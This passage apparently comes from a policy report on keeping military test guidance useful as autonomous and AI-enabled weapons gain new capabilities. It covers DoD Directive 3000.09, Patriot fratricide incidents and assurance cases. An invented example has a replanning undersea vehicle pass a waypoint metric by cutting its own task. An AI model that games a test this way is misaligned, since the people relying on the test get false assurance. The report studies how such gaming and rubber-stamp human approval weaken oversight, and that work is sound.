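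An outcome can be specific, however. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking whether it stops within a stated distance. The stopping distance is both a number and an outcome that matters to everyone on the road, so outcomes and metrics are not really alternatives. A drafter who has chosen an outcome still has to decide how to measure it and where to write down the required value.

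The Department of Defense uses a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything to show, in section 4.2.1, how drafters can specify too much or too little. Engineers who lack expertise in autonomy may write too much detail. They forbid the arm to touch objects while requiring it to grasp one, or they try to list the objects it must avoid and cannot list them all. Or they may delete all but the highest-level requirements about behaviour as untestable, so the designer no longer knows what the arm is supposed to do.

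### A stable duty with a revisable annex

One answer to the objection is to split the guidance into two parts. A short, stable part states the duty, and a technical annex gives the current measures and values, which officials can change quickly. The Pentagon already separates directives from lower-ranking documents, so it could split guidance this way.

Electrical safety has long worked this way. Insurers who were worried about fires founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to write standards for electrical equipment and test products against them. North American electrical codes now require certain products to be certified by an approved body, such as Underwriters Laboratories. Because the codes require certification but leave the tests to the laboratories, the laboratories can revise the tests without anyone rewriting the codes. As Trout and colleagues recount, the laboratories investigated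 arc-fault interrupters, which cut the power when a damaged wire starts to spark, in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996. The US code required the devices from 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though much else about houses changed in those years.

Four years from investigation to duty was fast enough for house wiring, but an AI agent's time horizon grows about 4,000-fold in that time if it doubles every four months. An annex helps only if someone revises it about as fast as the technology changes. A late annex can do more harm than having none, because people follow its old numbers, which still carry the duty's full authority.

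Frequent revision causes problems in long contracts. If a contract refers to the edition of the annex in force at signing, later revisions do not apply to that programme. If it refers to the latest edition, a contractor may have to repeat expensive tests every quarter, and results from different years will not be comparable.

People may also come to treat the annex as the whole of a developer's duty. A developer who has met every number in it will reasonably say that the work is done, and Goodhart's law applies again. Legal protection strengthens this tendency. Some proposals would give developers a defence in court for meeting a recognised standard, and Trout and colleagues warn that legislators could lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game.

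A new annex also cannot correct a false assumption in the stable text. If that text requires testing only before a system enters service, because it assumes the system will not change afterwards, revising the pass mark in an annex will not require anyone to test the system again.

Even the parts of guidance that are meant to stay fixed may not last. Executive Order 14110 was meant to create a lasting duty to report, under technical conditions that the commerce secretary had to define and regularly update. The president revoked the whole order after 15 months.

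### Assurance cases

Another approach is to let the developer choose the evidence and present it in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, such as that a vehicle is safe enough to survey a harbour. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the vehicle detects other vessels and that it stops when it loses contact with its operators. For each smaller claim, the developer gives the evidence, the reasoning that connects it to the claim, and the assumptions behind that reasoning.

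Guidance can fix the main claim and require an argument for it without prescribing a test. Developers can then use a better test when one appears, without waiting for a new edition. If a system gains an ability, a reviewer can check the assumptions to find which parts of the argument no longer hold. A list of passed tests does not allow this kind of review, because it does not record why anyone thought the tests were sufficient.

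The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for testing continuously over a system's life and for testing how an autonomous system makes decisions, but does not list them among its methods for dealing with badly written requirements. That omission seems right, since a developer can argue very carefully for a claim that nobody should have accepted as sufficient. If the main claim is that a system is "safe enough", somebody still has to define how safe that is, just as they would if the phrase appeared in a regulation.

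The greater danger is that the developer chooses the evidence and wants the system to pass. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2009 the official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious design flaws. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

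A rule that requires an assurance case needs to specify who reviews it. The reviewer should be independent of the developer and have the expertise and time to look for evidence against the claim. Such people are scarce, and an argument about a new kind of system takes longer to check than a test score. Two developers may also argue so differently that nobody can tell whose system is safer, whereas a common test, even a crude one, makes that comparison easy.

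### One requirement written three ways

An invented example shows how the choices work out. An uncrewed undersea vehicle surveys a harbour approach for mines. Before launch, its operators load a route with 40 waypoints, which they have spaced so that the strips of seabed in view of its sonar overlap. A drafter could write the test requirement in any of these ways:

- As a metric: in each of 20 trial runs, the vehicle shall pass within 10 metres of at least 95% of its planned waypoints.
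- As an outcome: the vehicle shall survey the assigned area well enough for a commander to judge whether ships can pass, and shall stay inside that area.
- As a process: before the vehicle goes to sea with any new power to choose its own actions, the programme shall analyse the hazards, test the vehicle in simulation and at sea, and obtain a written decision from an official independent of the developer.

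For the original vehicle, judging by the metric gives nearly the same result as judging by the outcome. A vehicle that reaches 38 of the 40 waypoints has surveyed nearly all of the seabed. It also stays inside the area because the operators checked the route.

A software update then lets the vehicle replan its mission. In one trial, fishing nets block five waypoints. The vehicle goes around the nets, adds its own waypoints and covers 97% of the seabed from different angles. In another, a strong current drains the battery. The vehicle deletes ten waypoints, reaches the other 30 and covers 75% of the seabed.

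The word "planned" in the metric could now mean either the route the operators loaded or the route as the vehicle has changed it.

| Requirement | Nets: 97% of the seabed covered | Current: 75% of the seabed covered |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, counting the loaded route | Fails, with 35 of 40 waypoints | Fails, with 30 of 40 |
| Metric, counting the vehicle's own route | Passes, with every waypoint reached | Passes, with 30 of 30 |
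| Outcome, with an annex requiring 95% coverage | Passes | Fails |
| Process | The official decides | The official decides |

Neither reading of the metric gives the right result in both trials. If the metric counts the loaded route, the developer also has a reason to switch replanning off during the trials, and the programme would then buy a vehicle that behaves differently at sea. If it counts the route the vehicle plans for itself, the vehicle can pass by reducing its own task.

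The outcome version still works, but only because the annex supplies a number. Without that number, one tester could accept 75% coverage and another could reject it. The clause about staying inside the area has also become more important. When operators set the whole route, a drafter might have cut it as unnecessary. Without the clause, a vehicle that detoured through a shipping lane would still meet the requirement.

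The evidence behind the outcome is also weaker now that the vehicle can replan. Twenty successful runs out of 20 show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 14%, and only in conditions like those in the trials. The trials covered most of what the vehicle would do on a fixed route, but a vehicle that replans can take a path nobody has tried. The annex should therefore now require more runs and a wider range of obstacles and currents.

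The process version applies as soon as the update arrives, because replanning is a new power to choose. If the drafter had written "any major software change", a manager under pressure could have called the update minor. But the process sets no standard for the decision, so an official who wants the vehicle in service could follow every step and still approve 75% coverage.

The most durable arrangement combines these versions, with the outcome, the boundary and the duty to review new capabilities in the stable text, and the 95% figure, the number of runs and the trial conditions in the annex. An assurance case would connect the two. It would also show, as a coverage score could not, that the developer's evidence for the vehicle staying inside the area depended on operators checking the route before launch. That evidence no longer holds once the vehicle can replan its route, so the developer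 has to provide other evidence, perhaps test results for a separate program that turns the vehicle back at the boundary.

The combined text would still miss some changes. For example, a later update might let the vehicle send its sonar contacts directly to an armed vessel nearby. The vehicle would make no more decisions on its own than before, so the review clause would not apply, and its coverage of the seabed would be the same. But a false contact that used to take up a few minutes of an analyst's time could now lead to an attack.

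## How well did the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons last?

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. According to the department's 2025 guidebook, the directive needed only minor changes even then. It lasted ten years, several times the working life of METR's test suites. That looks like strong evidence for tying guidance to outcomes and decisions instead of metrics, although the directive could also have lasted because it was rarely put to the test.

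### Duties tied to a function

The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition does not mention machine learning, computing power or any particular technique, so a missile running on hand-written rules and a drone running on a neural network both meet it if they pick their own targets.

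A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to attack.

Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats at the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

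Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they are fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stop an attack or request operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

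Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous ones, such as supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

A later version of an approved weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", and the military service that owns the weapon has to decide whether to submit it. The service can ask a departmental working group for advice.

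### What happens when the software changes

The testing clauses also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. After initial operational testing, any further change to a weapon must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states. The department's director of operational test and evaluation then directs "appropriate and tailored additional" testing of each new or revised operating state.

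The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. If testers find changes in the matrix, the director may order a new operational test of the whole system.

Suppose a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target, has five states: transit, search, track, attack and abort. It can make at most 20 different moves from one state to another (5 × 4). An update adds a sixth state, in which the munition hands its target over to another munition, and raises the maximum to 30 (6 × 5). Testers have to examine behaviour in the new state, and the director can order a test of the whole munition because the new moves may have side effects. The clause applies whether or not anyone foresaw target handover in 2012.

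The clause works less well for behaviour that a machine learns. If engineers retrain the network that recognises tanks, the munition still has the same five states and 20 possible moves, but different objects may now send it from search to track. Under the definition, a tester could count only the named states and find nothing new, or include the network's internal values in the vector and find a new state in almost every camera frame, which is far too many to test separately.

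The general duty to test any change still covers the retrained munition, but the stated purpose of that testing is to confirm that existing safety features have not got worse. A munition could pass even if it had learned to attack a kind of vehicle it used to ignore.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by a human operator | The same, but with "operator" in place of "human operator" |
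| Target selection | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Tests after a software change | Regression tests, which repeat earlier checks, and a search for new operating states | Best available methods, and a search for new operating states |
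| New or revised operating state | Further testing | Further testing, tailored to the state |
| AI | No separate clauses | Tests of robustness and of how quickly engineers can reprogram the algorithms, and consistency with the department's AI ethics principles of 2020 |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons defending crewed platforms and staffed bases | Also supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, and networked weapons based away from what they defend |
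| Senior reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research or acquisition, and the vice chairman |

The guidebook's claim holds up well for the central definition. Dropping the word "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The reviewers changed mostly because the department split its acquisition office in two in 2018. The 2023 text also set up the working group, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes as a way to help with the senior reviews.

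The department took a similar view when it published the new version. In an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core remained unchanged. But he listed advances in technology among the reasons for the update, along with changes in the department's structure and in the security environment. The date also fits the department's practice of updating or cancelling its documents within ten years, so that practice may have prompted the reissue as much as any new weapon did.

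The other changes are harder to call minor. The exemptions grew to include the defence of uncrewed vehicles, which had become much more common. The AI clauses filled a gap in the 2012 text, which covered AI-enabled weapons but required no tests specific to AI.

The rule on lost communications, which the 2023 text removed, was also useful to testers. It gave them an obvious test for every semi-autonomous drone, which was to cut the link and see what the drone did. Electronic warfare has since made lost links routine. The 2023 text still requires senior approval for a drone that is meant to choose its own targets after losing contact, because such a drone has an autonomous mode, but it no longer prompts testers to cut the link on every semi-autonomous drone.

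The directive's text could stay so stable partly because it doesn't set evaluation metrics or minimum thresholds of risk and reliability itself. It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee that work, much like pairing a stable duty with a revisable annex. Its references to other documents went out of date faster. For repeated cyber testing, the 2023 version cites Instruction 5000.89, which the department partly replaced within two years.

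### Good wording or few hard cases?

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of autonomous weapons described something that already existed. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably meets the definition. The Pentagon therefore only had to avoid tying an existing ability to a particular technique, rather than anticipate a new ability.

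Very little is public about how often anyone has used the senior review. The directive does not require the department to announce which weapons it has submitted, approved or refused. Just Security discusses several borderline weapons but names none that has gone through the review. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known direct Pentagon statement that it has not. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress ordered regular reports on approvals and deployments of such weapons, so legislators may know more than the public.

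Some weapons have been deliberately kept out of the contested category. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in practice, according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must decide whether to attack each target the drone finds. The drone therefore operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could work as an autonomous one.

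The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do, so a drone that can pick its own targets but has that function switched off fits both definitions. The directive's flow chart treats such a drone as semi-autonomous, because it exempts weapons "only intended to be used" that way. Commanders may not use the drone autonomously without approval. But if the restriction is a software setting or a standing order, someone can remove it without building anything new, and testers who tried only the intended mode will have no results for the autonomous one.

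The exemption also gives a programme manager an incentive to keep a human decision in the design, which is presumably what the department wants, but the incentive is just as strong when that decision has become a formality.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, AI-enabled weapons have hardly tested the review. Defensive weapons that run on hand-written rules may have fired without an operator choosing the target, but many of those were exempt from review. The department's ten years of experience are therefore good evidence that the definition was clear enough to use, but weak evidence that three senior officials can judge an AI-enabled weapon that chooses its own targets.

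Programmes also may not follow the surrounding guidance closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles and strategy. The office that helps teach people about them had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

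The Pentagon will probably use the review more. The same NDTV report describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor it. The directive classifies a weapon that selects and engages targets this way as autonomous, even though an operator can stop it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed and autonomous systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

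### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, which the guidebook had praised for needing so little change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue the update and ordered annual reviews afterwards "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The department's general rules already called for a yearly review of each document. The memorandum adds a specific reason for reviewing this one, but it does not name a capability or an event that should lead to a change. It also extends the yearly review to other national security guidance on AI. A separate clause gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House would review these methods before any publication, so they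 may not become public.

The memorandum could lead to either stricter or looser testing. It calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). A summary from his office lists six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops, with answers due by 26 June. The revision also put the directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls a relatively obscure policy document, at the centre of a wider argument in Washington about military AI.

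The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the rule in force. As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not published an update by 4 December.

The delay would not be surprising, because the 90 days contained only about 62 working days, too few for the department's normal schedule. Even with the drafting already done, a partial change started on the day of the memorandum would normally have taken until late October, and a full reissue until late January 2027. Senior officials can agree to a faster schedule, but there is no public sign that the department finished in time.

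The department may also have revised the directive without publishing it. Both earlier versions were public, but the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the text became known only when Bloomberg obtained a copy. So a contractor designing tests in December 2026 could not be sure from public documents which version of the directive its weapon would have to meet.

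### Does the definition cover software that picks the targets?

The order also revived a dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the important decisions are moving from the drone to the software that directs it. Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses a system called Delta to combine sensor reports, assign tasks and track who is flying what. Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon select targets and direct strikes without an operator.

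They therefore want the definition to cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They accept that the current definition is already based on function, but complain that people still apply it to the drone or munition that delivers the force.

Just Security argues for tightening the directive's terms instead of overhauling it, starting with "specific target group". The directive's examples of such a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose an operator sends a swarm of drones after such a formation, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though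 software decides which tanks were in the group.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Just Security also acknowledges that AI agents and networks of connected weapons could make a definition centred on the weapon system harder to apply. Applying the 2023 text to different arrangements shows where this difficulty arises.

| Arrangement | Likely result under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
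| Software selects a target and orders a drone to strike, with no operator involved | Autonomous, with senior review unless exempt |
| Software proposes targets and an operator approves each one | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| An operator approves a formation and software assigns drones to vehicles in it | Semi-autonomous while the formation remains a specific group |
| Software advises a commander but has no connection to a weapon | Probably outside the directive |

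When software selects a target and orders a strike, the problem is how people read the directive. It takes its definition of a weapon system from the department's dictionary, which includes both the weapon and the related equipment it needs to work. Software that selects targets and orders strikes is naturally part of that system, even if it runs on a server hundreds of miles away. The definition should still name software, to rule out the argument that a programme's drones only follow orders and its server is not a weapon.

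But the wording should stay close to the proposed definition. CSIS later describes its scope as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include software that plans fuel deliveries for a strike aircraft. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. If only a tenth of them needed both approvals, senior officials would face about 60 reviews.

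The directive's text has a gap when an operator approves each target, because the exemption from senior review does not depend on how long the operator has to check it. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to one operator, who has a minute to check each. A faster version proposes 600, which leaves six seconds. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the operator now has to catch 30 mistakes an hour instead of three. The weapon would remain semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because an operator still selects every target. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress at the hearing covered by Military Times that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control.

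The directive also requires semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand and to allow an appropriate level of human judgement. But it does not make how quickly operators give approval, or how often they make mistakes, a reason for further review. Expanding the definition to include software would not change this, because the definition would still depend on whether an operator intervenes, not on how well the operator does so.

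Networks expose another gap, because the directive's testing clauses are written for a system with an owner, a list of operating states and a moment when it enters service. A commander might connect targeting software to drones that different services bought separately, each of them tested and exempt as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids using them together as an autonomous weapon without approval, but does not specify which service should request approval or test the combination. With 400 types of drone, as many as Ukraine has, the software would need testing with each type after every update, and there would be 79,800 pairs of drone types that might interfere with each other.

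## How can guidance be checked against a capability it did not foresee?

A rule that requires an operator's approval can stay in force after the operator no longer has time to judge. The rule is then met on paper without anyone exercising judgement. Section 3.7 of the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, which covers evaluating existing guidance when a new capability appears, uses this problem in missile defence as its first example. Having a person make the decision seems to serve the department's aim of keeping human judgement over the use of force. But an incoming missile may leave so little time that the operator cannot respond, simply trusts the system, or refuses to trust it.

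The second example is traditional weapons procurement, which assumes that a system stays the same after deployment and needs no more testing. An autonomous system may show emergent behaviour, which nobody explicitly designed, as conditions around it change, even without a software update. A rule that requires new tests only after an update would miss this behaviour. The department also wants to know whether programmes have the money, incentives and organisation to test throughout a system's life. A requirement to test in service achieves little if the programme has already disbanded its test team.

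Section 3.7 warns that the military may deploy a capability before it is able to test it, and that slow guidance may hold the United States back while its adversaries advance. The department's answer is for developers to raise potential concerns early with their policy colleagues, and for policymakers to understand problems as they arise. The section gives no step-by-step procedure for checking guidance and does not specify who has to respond when a developer raises a concern.

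### The Patriot's automatic mode

The guidebook's missile defence example draws on the history of the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Hawley (2017) recounts that history in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. The system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

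The Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a very high risk of error. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can more easily mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. When the Army first fielded it in January 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode.

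Upgrades from 1988 gave the Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The new mission gave them a good reason to break the old rule, but the system could still misidentify aircraft, which was the reason for the rule. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came to rely on automatic mode, and after the war it reduced its crews' experience and training.

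Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of this course and discussed them with the people developing the system and its training, but his warnings had no effect. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired.

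Soon afterwards, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units below were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire. The interceptor's seeker looked for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it. One of the Army's technical investigators later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

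This history raises doubts about the remedy in section 3.7. A specialist had raised the right concern with the system's developers 11 years early, and it made no difference. Air defence units also had a requirement for "positive human control" that might have helped, but nobody had clearly defined it. In Hawley's experience, people considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

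Hawley, whose warning the Army had ignored, puts much of the blame on poor training and excessive trust in the system. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. A rule that relies on an operator's approval depends on the operator's skill and the software behind the display, so anyone checking the rule has to examine both.

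### A procedure for checking clauses

The steps below come from work on auditing, medicine and defence testing. The procedure that combines them is original to this report, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Record the assumption behind each clause and what would show that it no longer holds.
2. Describe the new capability: what the system can now do, how fast, under what conditions and with what human involvement.
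3. Ask of each clause whether it still applies to the system, whether its test still measures what the drafters wanted to know, and whether meeting it still protects against the harm they had in mind.
4. Classify any failure as a missing clause, a saturated measure, a false assumption or a wrong incentive.
5. If the system will be in use before anyone can revise the clause, issue an interim rule with an end date.
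6. Revise the clause.
7. Record what changed and why.

Drafters first have to record their assumptions when they write the guidance, because later readers may not be able to work them out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits of leading AI companies state the assumptions behind each finding, such as the model version and safety configuration, and that a finding lapse when a key assumption fails. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes one suggestion for medical guidelines, which is to focus later searches on the research that the original panel thought would be pivotal in requiring a revision.

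A recorded assumption might have helped with the Patriot. If the 1984 guidance had stated that crews must not use automatic mode because it cannot reliably tell friendly aircraft from threats, an officer who wanted to use it against Scuds would have had to explain what had changed, and nothing had. The officer might still have switched it on, since the alternative was to let the missiles through, but would have had a reason to keep friendly aircraft away.

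Section 3.5 of the guidebook defines three terms for human oversight that are useful in the second step. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and intervenes when necessary. With a human out of the loop, nobody oversees the decision. The Department of Defense notes that one system may move among all three, so testers also have to examine the transitions and cases in which an expected intervention never comes. Describing the system only as "human-supervised" would leave out most of this.

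The three questions in the third step help to identify the kind of failure, and each kind needs a different repair.

| If the answer is no | Likely failure | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clause still apply? | Missing clause | Add a clause or widen a definition |
| Does its test still measure what it should? | Saturated measure or false assumption | Use harder cases, or change what testers measure |
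| Does meeting it still protect people? | False assumption or wrong incentive | Change the duty itself |

The questions are best asked in this order because the first can be answered by reading the text, while the last may require new trials. But a reviewer should ask the remaining questions even after a yes. For example, the Patriot requirement for human control still applied in 2003, and units could claim to meet it.

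The Patriot's history also shows how interim rules can go wrong. The rule to keep launchers on standby created a new way to fire by mistake. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the opposite error by barring them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. An interim rule should therefore be checked against the same three questions as the clause it replaces, and crews should rehearse it before they depend on it.

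Skipping the last step causes trouble. *Updated recommendations*, a study of guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), found 21 updated guidelines but had to exclude four because they did not record the status of each recommendation. Testers would have the same difficulty with a new edition of their guidance if it did not record the status of each clause. Old test results still count if an editor has only tidied a clause, but they may not if the drafters have dropped an assumption.

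### The procedure applied to one clause

Take the clause "a human operator approves each engagement" and an air defence battery designed to shoot down aircraft. All the numbers in this example are invented. The operator has to decide between the moment the radar classifies a target and the last moment at which an interceptor can still reach it in time. If the radar classifies the target at distance R, the last useful launch comes when it is at distance L, and it approaches at speed v, the time available is

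W = (R − L) / v

With R at 50 kilometres, L at 25 kilometres and an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, the operator has 100 seconds. In simulator trials, trained operators take a median of 25 seconds to check a target properly. They complete 95 out of 100 checks within 60 seconds and 99 within 100 seconds. The drafters record their assumption that operators will have at least 60 seconds.

An upgrade then lets the battery engage ballistic missiles arriving at 2,000 metres a second. With the same distances, W falls to 12.5 seconds, and the true value is lower because a faster target requires an earlier launch. Only nine of the 100 checks were complete within 12.5 seconds, so the recorded assumption has failed. The description of the capability should include this failure and the battery's new automatic mode, which moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop.

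The clause clearly still applies in semi-automatic mode. Whether it applies in automatic mode depends on what "approves" means, because a programme could argue that an operator who does not stop an engagement has approved it. The drafters never had to decide whether that counts as approval, so the clause does not cover it.

The test for the clause is a log showing that an operator pressed the button before each launch. The test no longer measures judgement, because an operator who presses at once produces the same log as one who checks. The clause also does not protect friendly aircraft. In about nine cases out of ten, the operator must either approve without finishing the check or let the missile through.

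The main failure is a false assumption about time. The programme could also create a wrong incentive if it starts to score crews on how quickly they approve. Hawley describes a similar problem from before 2003, when the Army measured Patriot crews' readiness by how well they carried out set drills, which did not teach them to question the system.

Better operator training would not be enough here, because even if every check took half as long, only about half would be finished within 12.5 seconds. An interim rule could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles for no more than 90 days, and only when commanders have kept friendly aircraft out of a defined area. Crews would rehearse it first, including the order that switches the battery between the two modes.

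The revised clause could keep individual approval wherever operators have at least 60 seconds. For faster targets, a commander would decide in advance where, when and against what kinds of target the battery may fire automatically, and an operator could still stop it. This moves human judgement to a point where there is time for it, but nobody would judge each of these engagements separately. If a government considers that unacceptable, it has to give up the capability or find the operator more time, for instance with a radar that classifies missiles further away. Someone with authority has to make this choice, because the procedure can only show that it is needed.

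Testers also need a better measure than the approval log. They could show crews both real threats and false tracks without saying which are which. For example, two crews could each see 20 real threats and 20 false tracks, with enough time to check them.

| Crew | Real threats approved | False tracks approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Checks each target | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

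A trial containing only real threats would rank the first crew higher. A trial with both real threats and false tracks would show that the second crew is clearly better. It would also expose a crew that trusts nothing, because that crew would let real missiles through. It matters, too, whether crews expect the false tracks. According to Hawley, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

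Finally, the drafters record that they changed the clause because W had fallen below 60 seconds. If a new radar later classifies missiles at 150 kilometres, W rises to 62.5 seconds, and whoever maintains the guidance can see from this record that individual approval may be possible again.

Checking one clause at a time can miss a conflict between clauses. Before the F-18 was shot down, it made sense to use automatic mode against fast missiles and standby to get a second look, but the combination was dangerous. A reviewer who has checked every clause separately should therefore also rehearse the whole set with the people who will have to follow it.

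### Detecting that a check is due

The procedure starts only when somebody notices a new capability or a failed assumption. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. To help auditors notice changes in time, they suggest matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

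Under this proposal, a certificate would lose its status or carry a warning from the moment a material change occurred until auditors had reviewed it. Test guidance could work the same way. If the recorded minimum is 60 seconds and the battery's logs show 12.5, the clause would be flagged. Such a flag is easy to set for a time, a speed or a software version, but much harder for a statement like "operators understand the system well enough to overrule it". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. Reviewers will get more alerts than they can handle if the threshold is too low, while a threshold that is too high will leave outdated certificates officially valid.

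Public benchmarks are further behind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard record for AI test results, based on a review of 52 papers. Under its framework, evaluators should report later use and maintenance. In the working version, a benchmark's maintainers can state whether it is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. This would warn a tester about to rely on an abandoned benchmark, but the field is optional. If it is left blank, the display omits it, so an abandoned benchmark can look the same as one whose maintainers have not updated the record.

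Voluntary reporting has a poor record so far. When Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. They kept the scheme permissive because evaluators have tended not to adopt forms that add a lot of work. An organisation that writes binding guidance could be stricter and refuse to cite any benchmark without a stated status and an owner.

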